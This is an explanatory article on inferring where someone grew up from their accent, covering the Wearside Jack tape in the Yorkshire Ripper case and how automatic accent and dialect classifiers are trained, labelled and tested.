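# Inferring where a speaker grew up from their accent

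## What an accent can reveal about a person's origin

Inferring a person's origin from their accent means working out where they grew up from a sample of their speech. Most people do this without thinking when they hear a stranger talk. Phoneticians, who study the sounds of speech, do it for the police, and researchers have built software to do it. Some governments also order such an analysis when they doubt where an asylum seeker comes from. This is usually called language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO).

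An accent is the way a person pronounces a language, including its melody and rhythm. The best-known clue in England is the vowel of "bath". Most northerners use the short vowel of "cat", while most people in the south-east use the long vowel of "father". An equally useful clue in Arabic is the first consonant of the word for "heart", which is *qalb* in the written language and starts with a sound like a k from far back in the mouth. Speakers from Cairo and Damascus usually replace that sound with a catch in the throat and say *'alb*, while people across much of Iraq and the Gulf say *galb*. The word for "camel" separates Cairo from Damascus, because it starts with a hard g in Cairo and with the sound in the middle of "measure" in Damascus.

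A dialect is a form of a language that a region or group shares, and it differs from other forms in words and grammar as well as pronunciation. The Arabic word for "now", for example, is *dilwa'ti* in Cairo, *halla'* in Damascus and *daba* in Casablanca. Where a dialect ends and a separate language begins is partly a political matter. In *The "Sprekend Nederland" project and its application to accent location*, van Leeuwen and Orr (2016) recall that in 2007 the US standards institute NIST, which evaluates language-recognition software, added Hindi and Urdu as a pair to tell apart. Many linguists regard the two as one language, and someone who had annotated the recordings found them very hard to distinguish. The neutral word "variety" avoids having to decide, because it covers any language, dialect or accent treated as a single system.

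An accent indicates the speaker's place of socialisation, where they learned to speak as a child and adolescent, which may not be their birthplace. Someone born in Leeds whose family moved to Glasgow a year later will probably have a Glasgow accent.

### How children acquire an accent

Small children learn to speak from the people who look after them, so a three-year-old's vowels are largely those of the household. Over the next few years, as they mix with other children at nursery, at school and in the street, most children shift towards the speech of those children. Their accent has mostly settled by their late teens. This is why the daughter of Polish parents in Manchester usually grows up with a Manchester accent.

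Parents' speech sometimes leaves traces in a child's accent. Some local patterns are so irregular that a child has to learn them almost word by word. In traditional Philadelphia speech, "mad", "bad" and "glad" have a different vowel from "sad", and children who grow up in the area with parents from elsewhere often never fully learn which words take which vowel.

Accents vary by place because children's friends mostly live nearby. A new pronunciation spreads through conversation, so it travels easily between places whose people meet often and slowly across a moor or an estuary. Each generation of children passes the local mix of pronunciations to the next. By adulthood these habits are automatic, and few speakers could describe their own vowels, let alone replace them all at will. A later move can still alter an accent.

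Van Leeuwen and Orr tried to define a speaker's origin mathematically. In their most general definition, origin is a probability distribution over places that changes with time, p(x(t)), where x is a location and t is the speaker's age. To reduce that to one map, they weight each period of life by how readily a person picks up an accent at that age. Reducing the map further to one average location can give nonsense. For example, a person who has lived on both the east and west coasts of the United States comes out as a native of the middle. The smartphone app behind their Dutch data therefore asked users several questions to which one person can give different answers, including where they went to primary school, where they went to secondary school, where they had lived longest and where on a map they would place their own accent.

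### From a sound to a passport

Suppose a woman leaves a voice message in Arabic, saying *'alb* for "heart" and *halla'* for "now". A listener might conclude that she is Syrian. Reaching that conclusion takes four steps, and each depends on something the listener cannot confirm from the message alone.

The listener can infer a variety from the woman's sounds, here the urban speech of the Levant, only by assuming that they are her habitual sounds, since people imitate others and drift towards the speech of whoever they are talking to. The sounds must also distinguish this variety from its neighbours, and they must come from the speaker. Software can fail the last condition by sorting recordings on something other than the voice. Van Leeuwen and Orr cite an experiment by Bock and Shamir on recordings that volunteers from eight accent regions had made for a public collection. The program sorted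 the accents perfectly using one second of silence from each recording, because it used differences in recording quality.

The next step is to infer the region from the variety. This assumes that the variety is tied to a place and that someone has mapped it recently enough for the map to still be accurate. Some varieties belong mainly to a social class (sociolects) or to an immigrant community (ethnolects). For example, a speaker with the long vowel in "bath" may have grown up in Surrey or attended an expensive school in Yorkshire.

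A listener who hears a woman speak Arabic with a Damascus accent can be wrong to conclude that she grew up in that region. She may have learned her Arabic from Damascene parents in Berlin, or picked up the accent after moving to Damascus.

Her accent alone does not show that she is Syrian, because nationality depends on law, and ethnic group depends on descent and identification. People in Damascus, Beirut, Amman and Jerusalem share many of the speech features in her message. A Palestinian who grew up in Damascus may sound like the neighbours but hold no Syrian passport.

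Each step in the inference adds doubt. If each of the four steps held 90% of the time when the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 66% of the time. The 90% figure is invented, and in real cases some steps are much stronger than others. An expert can therefore be confident about a speaker's vowels without being as confident about the speaker's nationality.

### Related tasks

People often confuse accent inference with two related tasks. One is language identification, which determines which language a recording contains. This already gives some information about place. As van Leeuwen and Orr put it in formal terms, recognising that someone is speaking Dutch narrows the likely locations to roughly where Dutch speakers live. Accent inference narrows them further by using differences within the language. The two tasks are technically similar, and NIST's 1996 evaluations treated General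 and Southern American English as two "languages" for software to detect.

Speaker recognition means identifying who is talking or, more often, deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. It depends on features that distinguish one voice from others, whereas an accent is by definition shared by many people, so two recordings with the same accent may come from two neighbours. A British murder inquiry of the 1970s involved both speaker recognition and inferring origin from accent, but it went wrong at a step that was part of neither task.

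### The Wearside Jack tape

Peter Sutcliffe, whom the press called the Yorkshire Ripper, murdered 13 women in northern England between 1975 and 1980. On 18 June 1979, before Sutcliffe had been identified, West Yorkshire Police received a cassette on which a man calling himself Jack claimed to be the killer and taunted the officer in charge. The police already had three letters from the same sender, all postmarked Sunderland.

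The police took the tape to Stanley Ellis, a dialectologist at the University of Leeds who had spent years recording rural speech across England. En clair's *The Yorkshire Ripper, part 3 of 5* (2019), an episode of a forensic linguistics podcast from Lancaster University, describes his work in detail. The police told him nothing about where the tape had come from. On first hearing it, he judged that the speaker was from the north-east, though not from Tyneside, the area around Newcastle, and most probably from around Sunderland on the River Wear. He learned of the postmarks only afterwards, so their agreement with his opinion gives it some independent support.

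Ellis based much of his reasoning on vowels. The first word on the tape is "I", which the speaker pronounces with a gliding vowel, as in "eye", whereas a North Yorkshire speaker would say something closer to a flat "ah". Ellis excluded both North Yorkshire and Tyneside on that word, and "strike" supported his conclusion. The vowel in "house", "down" and "about" fitted Sunderland. He compared the tape with recordings of Sunderland schoolchildren and police officers, then toured the area's pubs and clubs with a young constable and two tape recorders, one to play the message and one to record people's comments. He was more interested in their pronunciation than their opinions, and people talk more naturally in a pub than in a police station. In Castletown, a village on the edge of Sunderland, he met a retired man whose sounds, intonation, rhythm and tempo closely resembled those on the tape.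 Farther north, people sounded less like the speaker, and at Boldon Colliery Ellis was hearing Tyneside speech.

Ellis told the police that the speaker had been "brought up in the Southwick or Castletown areas", two places about two miles apart, and warned that the speaker might no longer live there. Ellis was careful to identify only where the speaker had been socialised.

Nobody could check it for 26 years. In 2005 DNA from an envelope led detectives to John Humble, a Sunderland man who had lived on the Ford Estate, across the Wear from both villages, when he sent the tape. Ellis had come within two miles of that address, by the reckoning of En clair's *The Yorkshire Ripper, part 5 of 5* (2019). Humble had gone to secondary school on the same estate, so the estimate was about as good for his upbringing as for his home. It was still a near miss. After the arrest The Independent quoted a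 man who said he was Humble's nephew and that his uncle had no links with Castletown. (The same man was certain that the voice on the tape was not his uncle's, so his word needs some caution.)

An error of two miles, though tiny on a dialect map, is serious for police going door to door. According to En clair's *The Yorkshire Ripper, part 4 of 5* (2019), the police seem to have questioned practically everyone in Castletown but not in Southwick, and they never reached Humble.

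After arresting Humble, the police needed speaker recognition because the DNA proved only that he had licked an envelope, and many men his age in Sunderland shared his accent. The forensic phoneticians Peter French and Philip Harrison compared the voice quality, intonation and vowel acoustics on the tape with those in his police interviews, and later with those in a new recording of him reading the message aloud. He confessed within hours of their preliminary findings, and in 2006 a court sentenced him to eight years.

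Ellis had been nearly right about the speaker's origin. The disaster came from the belief that the speaker was the murderer. Senior officers thought the letters contained details only the murderer could know. The sender claimed to have killed a woman in Preston, and saliva on an envelope came from a man with the same blood type as her killer, a type found in about 6% of men. But newspapers had already linked the Preston case to the series, and Sutcliffe had not committed that murder. Inspector Zackrisson, a Northumbria detective, worked out that a diligent newspaper reader could have written everything in the letters. He also noticed that the first two, posted in March 1978, did not mention Yvonne Pearson, who was already dead but whose body had not been found. The real killer would have had good reason to mention her if he wanted to prove his identity.

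Ellis and his Leeds colleague Jack Windsor Lewis came to the same view, and both submitted reports in September 1979. *R v John Samuel Humble* recounts that the police ignored their warning. A notice of 13 September had already told forces across the country that they could eliminate a man from the inquiry if his accent was "dissimilar to a North Eastern (Geordie) accent". The notice also used "Geordie" more loosely than Ellis did. He reserved the term for Tyneside, which he had ruled out, although Windsor Lewis used it for the whole district.

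In the official review, *The Yorkshire Ripper Case*, Byford (1981) did not fault the decision to look for the man on the tape, but he called the use of the letters and tape to eliminate suspects "indefensible". He held that police should eliminate a suspect only when facts make the person's involvement impossible, for instance because he was in a closed prison at the time. An accent could not meet that standard in this case even if the speaker had been the killer, because every interviewing officer would have had to recognise Wearside speech by ear, and the killer would have had to use it in every interview.

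Twelve days after the notice, a senior detective, Peter Gilrain, ruled that accent alone was no longer enough to eliminate a suspect. But the notice had already gone out, and in early October the police began a huge publicity campaign about the letters and tape. As a result, Byford concluded, ordinary detectives still treated anyone without a north-eastern accent as relatively unimportant. Sutcliffe came from Shipley in West Yorkshire and had a local accent. A friend who suspected him dismissed his suspicions because of the accent, and detectives who had a sample of Sutcliffe's handwriting cleared him because it did not match the letters. Three women died and two were severely injured while the hoax diverted the inquiry.

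The same belief may have protected Humble. The police had described the killer as someone who probably drove for a living, and En clair suggests that people who knew Humble's voice discounted him because he could not drive. Sutcliffe told the police after his arrest that he had felt safe while they were looking for a Geordie.

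## How accent and dialect classifiers are trained

Stanley Ellis could place the voice on the Wearside tape because he had spent years listening to people whose home villages he knew. An accent classifier also depends on examples of known origin. It is a program that gives each label on a list a score and assigns the recording to one of them. Engineers collect thousands of recordings, attach a label such as "Egypt" or "Scottish" to each, and adjust the program until its output mostly matches the labels. They can then run it on recordings of unknown origin.

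Hanani et al. (2013) give a common reason for building accent classifiers, which is that accents make speech hard for software to transcribe. A system that identified the accent first could switch to a vocabulary and a model of sounds that suit the speaker. Most of the engineers have no interest in where a particular person comes from. For transcription, it makes no difference whether a woman with a Damascus accent grew up in Damascus or learned her Arabic from her parents in Berlin, though that may be the only thing that matters to a tribunal.

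Suppose someone runs that woman's voice message, with its *'alb* for "heart" and *halla'* for "now", through a current system, such as the one that won the 2025 NADI contest in identifying spoken Arabic dialects. *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (Elleuch, Saidi and colleagues, 2025) describes how that system works. A large neural network converts the sound into a sequence of lists of numbers, each covering a fraction of a second. A second component averages these lists into one, giving some moments more weight than others. The resulting list, called an embedding, summarizes the whole recording. A final layer turns the embedding into a score for each of eight countries, and the system picks the country with the highest score.

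### The recordings

The system learned most of what it encodes about Arabic dialects from a collection of recordings called ADI-20. Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues (*ADI-20*, 2025) assembled its 3,556 hours of speech, which cover 19 dialects and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news bulletins and official speeches. Most of the recordings came from an older collection, ADI-17, whose makers had gathered about 3,000 hours from YouTube.

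ADI-17 was badly unbalanced, with 31 times as much Iraqi speech as Jordanian. Iraqi, Egyptian and Mauritanian made up more than half of the total, and the dataset had no Tunisian, Bahraini or Modern Standard Arabic. The team added 271 hours of Bahraini from YouTube, 143 hours of Tunisian from an existing dataset and 68 hours of Modern Standard Arabic, mostly from broadcast news. They also added Jordanian and Sudanese speech until each reached 53 hours, the amount available for Yemeni. Somali and Eritrean speakers of Arabic are still missing because recordings are hard to find.

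Imbalance matters because a program trained on 31 Iraqi clips for every Jordanian one can reduce its errors by labeling unclear clips Iraqi. The simplest remedy is to discard recordings from the overrepresented dialects. When the team cut ADI-17 to 53 hours per dialect, less than a third of the data, performance hardly changed. The NADI winner used a subset of ADI-20 balanced in the same way.

Before training, the team split every passage longer than 30 seconds and discarded those shorter than three seconds. The classifier therefore labels each clip separately. A five-minute interview becomes at least ten clips, which may get different labels, and the user has to decide how to combine them.

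### What a label records

*Transformer-based Arabic Dialect Identification* (2020) explains that the labels in ADI-17 come from the country of the YouTube channel, that they may be wrong, and that people checked only the 57 hours set aside for development and testing. Nobody asked the speakers where they grew up, so a Syrian guest on an Iraqi channel's talk show would be labeled Iraqi. Scattered mistakes do limited damage because correct labels outnumber them, but consistent ones would be worse. If many Syrian presenters worked for Emirati channels, the program would learn to associate a Syrian accent with the Emirates.

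Arabic researchers have used many such substitutes for a speaker's origin. *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023) lists several from collections of written Arabic, including the country of the video that a comment appeared under and the home country of the singer whose lyrics were copied. For speech, *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification* (2023) drew 91,365 videos from a collection built by searching YouTube with keywords for 319 Arab cities. The person talking in a video found this way may be a tourist. The same study also selected television dramas in seven national dialects, where the label records the dialect that the actors perform.

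Some training labels come from speakers' own descriptions of their accents. Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers reading sentences, lets contributors state their accent. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Common Voice among many other sources in *Voxlect* and warn that such labels contain errors. Someone who left Glasgow at six may still choose "Scottish", and a speaker from Edinburgh may choose "British". Feng and colleagues discarded every English recording labelled "British" because the word does not distinguish Scotland from England.

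Asking speakers about their schools and moves best indicates where they were socialised. Van Leeuwen and Orr's Dutch app asked about both, but volunteers could skip questions, and two months after launch only about half had answered "Where do you come from?"

The remaining option is to have people label recordings by ear. Ali, Dehak and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Dialect Detection in Arabic Broadcast Speech*, used test clips from Al Jazeera that between three and nine paid online judges had labelled this way. Of 200 clips from people the researchers expected to speak Gulf Arabic, the judges labelled 82 as Gulf Arabic, 106 as Modern Standard Arabic and eight as Levantine, and could not settle the other four. The speakers may well all have come from the Gulf, since educated Arabs often switch to the standard language on television. Labels based on biography would have taught the program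 that formal Arabic is a Gulf dialect, but labels based on listening don't show where the people in those 106 clips came from.

A trained linguist would judge the clips more finely, but the labels would still record how the speech sounded, not where the speaker grew up. A program trained on those labels learns to reproduce the linguist's judgments, including the mistaken ones. When a vendor reports that its software is right nine times out of ten, it means that the software's output matched the labels that often, however those labels were made.

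### Counting sounds

Engineers have changed their methods several times, and those in the next few paragraphs are now mostly out of use. Early systems measured features that phoneticians already knew to be informative. *Advanced accent/dialect identification and accentedness assessment with multi-embedding models* (Ghorbani and Hansen, 2023) describes a 2005 system that separated American from Indian English using the second and third formants, two of the resonances that give a vowel its quality. It used a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the sounds of an accent as a set of overlapping clouds, dense where sounds are common and thin where they are rare. The engineer fits one set of clouds to each accent, then calculates which set makes a new recording most probable.

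Phone-sequence methods use the order of sounds, which a mixture model of this kind ignores. A phone is a single speech sound, and a program called a phone recogniser writes out a recording as a string of them. Ali and colleagues used 36 symbols and counted every run of up to four. In the woman's message, the run for *'alb* would count towards Levantine or Egyptian and against Gulf. Ali and colleagues also counted words in an automatic transcript with a vocabulary of 55,000, where *halla'* would point to the Levant. Another program then looked for the boundary that best separated the study's five varieties.

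The method that beat both in their tests was the i-vector. It starts from one very large mixture, here with 2,048 clouds, fitted to a wide range of speech. For each new recording the software moves the centres of the clouds to fit what it finds there. The equation is

M = u + Tv

where u lists all the original centres and M lists them after the move. The matrix T, learned from the training data, holds the main directions in which recordings tend to differ. The short list v is the i-vector, which records how far this recording lies along each direction. In this study it had 400 numbers, and a further step condensed them to the four that best separated the five varieties. The whole Arabic training set came to 52.5 hours, about as much as ADI-20 holds for its smallest dialect.

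Besides accent, an i-vector reflects the speaker's vocal tract, the microphone and the room, and later steps have to remove those influences.

### Comparing a speaker's own vowels

*ACCDIST* (Huckvale, 2004) keeps differences in vocal tract out of the comparison between speakers from the start. A tall man and a small girl from the same street in Leeds produce very different resonances in "bath", so comparing their vowels directly is misleading. Huckvale's method first measures the distances between sounds within each person's speech. For both the man and the girl, the vowel of "bath" is close to that of "cat" and far from that of "father", while for two speakers from Surrey the pattern is reversed. The software fills a table with the distances between many pairs of sounds, then calculates how well one speaker's table correlates with another's or with the average table for an accent.

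In a test with 14 accents of the British Isles, this method made half as many errors as comparing the sounds directly. In *Hierarchical Clustering of Speakers into Accents with the ACCDIST Metric*, Huckvale (2007) used the tables to sort 275 speakers into groups without labels. This is difficult because a method influenced by physical differences between speakers could easily group them by sex instead of accent.

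Y-ACCDIST, a version developed at York, adapts the idea to police casework as an aid for a human analyst. It needs a transcript of the recording to identify which stretch of sound is the vowel of "bath" and which is the vowel of "cat". Transcribing 3,000 hours of YouTube would be impractical, but the extra work is worthwhile for a single disputed tape because an expert can open the table and point to the pairs of vowels behind the result.

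### Borrowed neural networks

Neural networks replaced i-vectors in most research. An x-vector is an embedding made of the numbers from an inner layer of a network trained on a task with plentiful data. The network processes short slices of sound along with their neighbours, averages the results over the whole recording and passes them to an output layer. ECAPA-TDNN is an improved version of this network that gives more weight to informative slices.

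Speaker recognition and language identification, two related tasks, supplied plentiful data. Ghorbani and Hansen used two pretrained ECAPA-TDNN networks, one trained on more than a million clips of celebrities and the other on YouTube speech in 107 languages. They combined the embeddings from these networks with those from a third, which they had trained only on accents, and the combination classified accents better than the accent network alone. They also began training with the longest clips and gradually added shorter ones, since even people struggle to place an accent from one or two words. The celebrity network's embeddings were designed to tell people apart, so they also carry traces of age, sex, emotion and speaking style. That is a drawback for anyone who wants evidence of accent only, and Huckvale had tried to exclude this kind of information.

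Current systems start from much larger networks. Self-supervised encoders such as wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and the multilingual MMS learn from speech without labels; wav2vec 2.0 is trained to predict hidden parts of a recording. OpenAI instead trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio, mostly to transcribe it. To fine-tune such a network as a dialect classifier, engineers remove any part that generates text, add a small output layer and continue training on recordings with dialect labels.

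The NADI winner is a fine-tuned Whisper model. Elleuch and colleagues left its first 16 layers unchanged and trained the rest, first on the balanced part of ADI-20 and then on about 15 hours of speech that the contest organisers supplied. During training, they added noise to the recordings and changed the playback speed so that the model would depend less on particular recording conditions.

Some of these networks' advantage comes from their size. Elleuch and colleagues found that ECAPA-TDNN slightly outperformed a version of Whisper with about the same number of adjustable values, roughly 20 million. Only versions of Whisper several times larger did better than ECAPA-TDNN. An expert can identify the vowel that decided an answer from an ACCDIST table, but not from a network in which hundreds of millions of values contribute to each answer.

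### Eight percentages that must add up to 100

The last step turns raw scores into percentages, almost always by a formula called softmax. If a classifier has K labels and gives them the raw scores s₁ to s_K, the share for label i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)]

The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive and widens the gaps between them. Dividing each result by the total gives shares that add up to one.

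The eight countries in the NADI contest were Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Mauritania, Morocco, Palestine, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. Syria was not on the list. With invented raw scores, the woman from Damascus might come out like this:

| Label | Raw score | exp(score) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 2.0 | 7.39 | 48% |
| Palestine | 1.5 | 4.48 | 29% |
| Egypt | 0.5 | 1.65 | 11% |
| Each of the other five | −1.0 | 0.37 | 2.4% |

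A reader who saw only the last column would think she was probably Jordanian. This happens because the classifier uses a closed set, a fixed list of labels from which it must assign one even when none is right. Even a recording in Finnish would produce eight percentages adding up to 100. The shares measure only how the labels compare with one another, not how well any of them fits. If every raw score in the table were five points lower, each exponential would shrink by the same factor, which would cancel in the division and leave the shares unchanged.

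If the classifier also had a label for Syria and gave it a raw score of 4, Syria would get 78% and Jordan would drop to 11%, even though the woman would sound just as much like Jordanian speakers as before.

Some systems include an "Other" label, which helps only with speech that resembles the training examples engineers put in that category. In NIST's language-recognition evaluations, as van Leeuwen and Orr describe them, systems instead make a separate yes-or-no decision about each label, so a system can reject them all.

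### Who decides the list

Changing the set of labels can make a classifier's task much easier or harder, even when the recordings stay the same. *Analyzing Language and Geographical Variation in Speech Representations Across 60 Indic Languages* (2026) labelled the same 1,158 hours of Indian speech in two ways, first by language alone, which gave 60 labels, and then by language and district together, which gave 386. The second scheme requires the program to distinguish between Hindi speakers from different districts, who all share one label under the first.

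For the English accent classifier *AccentCL*, Tseng, Quamer and colleagues (2026) merged an older program's 16 labels, mostly countries, into five regions: North America, the British Isles, Australasia, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They argue that national borders make poor accent boundaries, since speakers from the American South and Northeast often differ more from each other than Americans and Canadians do. They also had too few recordings to separate some of the finer labels reliably.

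Both reasons are sound, but the merger does not solve the first problem, because the South and the Northeast still share a label, now with Canada as well. The merger also makes correct answers less useful. AccentCL would probably have labelled the Wearside tape "British Isles", which is correct but would not have helped West Yorkshire Police. None of the five regions includes Africa or the Caribbean, so the classifier cannot correctly label a speaker from Lagos or Kingston. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy with five labels and about 6% with 16, so accuracy figures from the two lists are not comparable.

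AccentCL also shows how engineers now deal with uneven data. It uses the outputs of four layers of Whisper, leaves Whisper unchanged, and trains only the parts that come after. During training, the software adds a bonus to each accent's score, with larger bonuses for accents that are more common in the data. The network then gains little by favouring common accents itself, and the engineers remove the bonus when they put the program to use. A second correction deals with differences in recording quality, which let an earlier program sort accents from one second of silence. It penalises the network when an accent's average embedding differs between one collection of recordings and the others, so that the embeddings of Indian speakers recorded in a studio end up near those of Indian speakers recorded on phones.

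With funding from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, Tseng and colleagues then added labels to the finished program. When they trained it only on recordings of Spanish-accented English, the sixth label, it lost nearly all its ability to recognise the five original regions. They largely prevented this by mixing in 2,000 stored clips for each old label and penalising departures from the earlier program's answers. They then added Chinese-accented English as a seventh label. The two new labels describe a speaker's first language, while the other five describe a region, so someone who grew up speaking Spanish in Los Angeles could fit two labels.

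Voxlect has the widest coverage of the recent projects. Feng and colleagues used more than two million training clips from 30 public collections to train classifiers for 11 groups of languages: English, Arabic, Mandarin with Cantonese, Tibetan, the languages of India, Thai, Spanish, French, German, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese. They fine-tuned the speech models Whisper, MMS and WavLM with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains small additions to it. Coverage is uneven, with about 545,000 training clips for Mandarin and Cantonese and fewer than 15,000 for Italian. Korean and the indigenous languages of Africa are absent.

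Many of Voxlect's categories reflect the data available. German has one label for North Rhine-Westphalia and another for the rest of Germany, because that state supplied so many of the recordings. French speakers from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany share a label because there were too few of them to separate. Feng and colleagues left Colombians out of one Spanish collection because Colombia spans two of the dialect areas. For Arabic, they could not obtain the data with 17 national labels, so they used four broad dialect groups plus the standard language.

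As a result, three well-made systems could give the woman from Damascus three different labels. Voxlect might label her Levantine and a classifier trained on all of ADI-20 might label her Syrian, while the NADI winner would have to assign her to another country. Only "Levantine", the least specific label, avoids dividing a shared way of speaking along a state border. Elleuch and colleagues call treating each country as having its own dialect "a common working assumption".

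### Predicting a point on the map

A classifier can avoid borders altogether by predicting coordinates. Ordinary training treats all wrong labels as equally wrong, so mistaking Damascus for Beirut, 85 kilometres away, costs as much as mistaking it for Casablanca, some 4,000 kilometres away. Foley, Wiesner and colleagues (2024), in *Where are you from?*, trained networks to reduce the distance instead. The final layer produces three numbers, which the software scales so that they mark a point on the surface of a globe. The loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small, is based on the great-circle distance, the shortest route over the surface between the predicted point and the true one:

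d = R · arccos[sin φ sin φ* + cos φ cos φ* cos(λ − λ*)]

Here φ and λ are the predicted latitude and longitude, φ* and λ* are the true ones, and R is the radius of the Earth, about 6,378 kilometres.

The "true" point still has to come from a label. Foley and colleagues recorded radio stations from around the world, kept about 3,700 hours of speech and labelled each clip with the station's location. They reasoned that an FM signal reaches only about 70 kilometres, so the people on air are probably at least intelligible to those who live nearby. They list exceptions, including relayed programmes, stations for immigrant communities and an American who appears regularly on Australian news. In a second test, the speakers' languages were known but their homes were not, so the team gave each language one point on the map. They placed all of Latin American Spanish at a point in Peru, so a network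 that correctly placed a Mexican in Mexico would have been marked thousands of kilometres off. Such choices account for part of the best model's average error of roughly 650 kilometres on that test.

Predicting a single point also works poorly for people whose accent reflects two places. Foley and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with every station location as a label, which can in principle give high scores to two distant places. This classifier again uses softmax over a closed list, although a very long one. They knew of no large collection that records more than one origin per speaker, so nobody could properly train or test a system to identify two origins.

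Location can also help train a network to identify languages. *Geolocation-Aware Robust Spoken Language Identification* (2025) trains a network to identify the language being spoken and predict how far that language's home lies from 299 points spread evenly over the Earth. Because the coordinates belong to the language rather than the speaker, the extra task helps the network organise languages but does not locate speakers.

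### Adding a transcript

Some systems use both sound and wording, which give partly separate clues. The simplest method is to combine the scores of an acoustic classifier and a text-based one. Ali and colleagues did this with i-vectors and phone sequences, weighted equally, and improved accuracy slightly because the two classifiers made different mistakes. Adding word counts to phone counts did not improve accuracy, and they concluded that the two captured much the same information.

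Automatic transcripts can lose the evidence of accent and dialect that a classifier needs. Software trained mainly on the standard language may write the standard word for "now" where a speaker said *halla'*. Phone recognisers similarly tend to output the expected pronunciation instead of the actual one. Speakers can also adopt or avoid words on purpose more easily than vowels.

Even so, transcripts of sounds have recently done well against the newer embeddings. In *PRiSM*, Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to locate speakers from 12 states and territories across northern India's Hindi belt, using the coordinates of their postcodes as labels. One set of systems received only a string of phone symbols, with no intonation or voice quality. Another received embeddings from the networks that had produced such strings. The systems using symbols were off by 146 kilometres on average and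 those using embeddings by 253, in a region about 1,500 kilometres wide.

One clue to a speaker's origin was a doubled consonant, which the phone recogniser transcribed. Speakers of Bangru, a dialect of Haryana, lengthen the middle of some words, so that the English loanword "cooler" sounds like *kullar*. The comparison was not quite even, because the software that processed the symbols tracked their order, unlike the software that processed the internal numbers. The gap narrowed for most of the networks when the software for the internal numbers used all of a network's layers instead of only the last. All the test recordings came from postcodes that were also in the training data, so the 146 kilometres is weak evidence of how accurately the systems would place a speaker from a village outside those postcodes.

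## How to test a classifier and what the tests show

Engineers test a classifier by running it on labelled recordings they kept out of its training and counting how often its answers match the labels. The result depends partly on how they count, but much more on how closely the test recordings resemble the training recordings. In published tests, the test recordings often resemble the training recordings far more than an asylum interview would.

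### Accuracy, recall and distance

Accuracy is the share of test recordings that the classifier labels correctly. It is misleading when the groups differ in size. Suppose 90 of 100 test recordings are of speakers from region A and 10 are of speakers from region B. A program that always answers "A" has an accuracy of 90%.

Unweighted average recall (UAR) exposes the trick. Recall is the share of one label's speakers that the classifier gets right. Here it is 100% for A and 0% for B, so the average is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. For K labels with recalls r₁ to r_K,

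UAR = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

Random guessing gives an average recall of 50% with two labels, 33% with three and 11% with nine. Some studies instead report macro F1, which also averages over the labels but combines recall with precision. Precision is the share of recordings given a label that belong to it, so a classifier that assigns one label too often scores lower.

If the 100 test speakers are a fair sample of the people the program will be used on, accuracy still estimates how often it will be right overall. But recall for B is more relevant to a person from region B, because the 90 correct answers about region A don't show how well the program identifies speakers from B.

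When a system predicts a point on a map, engineers measure the distance between that point and the true one. They usually report the median, or middle, error because a few huge misses can distort the mean. Errors of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 1,000 kilometres have a median of 60 and a mean of 240. Either figure should be compared with a baseline, such as the error of a program that ignores the recording and always predicts the average location of the training speakers. In a small country, that program can have a fairly low error.

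Nobody has a settled way to score a prediction for someone with two origins. Van Leeuwen and Orr considered drawing one place at random from the predicted distribution and another from the true one, then averaging the distance between them over many draws. They pointed out that even a perfect prediction would have a non-zero error. For a speaker whose origin is split equally between Leeds and Glasgow, which are some 290 kilometres apart, a correct prediction would have an average error of about 145 kilometres.

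### The same voices in training and testing

If one person's recordings appear in both the training and the test data, a classifier can find the right label by matching the voice. Researchers call this speaker leakage. A speaker-independent test prevents it by putting all of a speaker's recordings in either the training data or the test data.

Engineers can easily make this mistake when they divide their data. They cut interviews into clips of a few seconds and often split the clips in fixed proportions, for example 80% for training, 10% for adjusting the program and 10% for testing. Everyone interviewed then appears in all three sets. Kuparinen (2026), in *Effects of Speaker Bias in Dialect Identification and Automatic Transcription*, measured how much this inflates the results. The Finnish data had 99 interviews from 50 places in eight dialect areas, mostly recorded in the 1960s. The Norwegian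 data had 465 speakers from nine areas. Kuparinen used a pretrained network to turn each clip into an embedding and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings, first with each speaker's clips spread across training and testing, then with each interview kept entirely in one set.

| Condition | Finnish accuracy | Norwegian accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same speakers in training and test | 89.8% | 92.6% |
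| Same speakers, one artificial voice per dialect in training | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| New speakers in the test | 33.4% | 64.5% |
| New speakers, training clips also copied with altered pitch and noise | 32.9% | 65.0% |
| New speakers, training clips also copied into one other voice | 26.9% | 65.3% |
| New speakers, training clips also copied into four other voices | 38.1% | 62.9% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 11.1% |

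When no speaker appeared in both the training and test data, the Finnish classifier's score fell by 56 percentage points and the Norwegian classifier's by 28. These drops alone do not prove that the classifiers had been recognizing individual voices, because clips from the same interview also share a room, a microphone and a topic.

The second row, which Kuparinen calls "voice per dialect", directly tests whether the classifier relies on voices. Voice-conversion software makes a recording sound like another person while keeping the words and most of the pronunciation. Kuparinen converted the training clips so that every dialect had exactly one voice, then tested the classifier on the original, unconverted clips. The training and test clips still came from the same people talking about the same things. A classifier that relied on pronunciation should still have worked, but accuracy fell to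 about 17% in both languages. The classifier had learned to tell apart a few artificial voices, none of which was in the test clips.

A good deal of the dialect survived the voice conversion, judging by another of Kuparinen's experiments. Software trained on the same converted Finnish clips learned to transcribe dialect speech phonetically, with about 17% of characters wrong. A text classifier working from its transcripts reached a macro F1 of 46%, against 16% for the classifier working from sound. The control is still an extreme case, since a real collection almost never has one voice per dialect. Voices are a less reliable shortcut when each dialect has many speakers, which may be one reason the Norwegian classifier's score fell less. Kuparinen suggests that the Norwegian dialects in the data may also differ more clearly.

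Transcripts contain no voice, so they give some idea of what else helps a classifier recognise individual speakers. The accuracy of a classifier using human transcripts of the Finnish interviews fell from 77.8% to 65.2% when it was tested on new speakers, presumably because people repeat favourite words and subjects. It was still almost twice as accurate as the classifier using sound, but for Norwegian, sound worked better than text.

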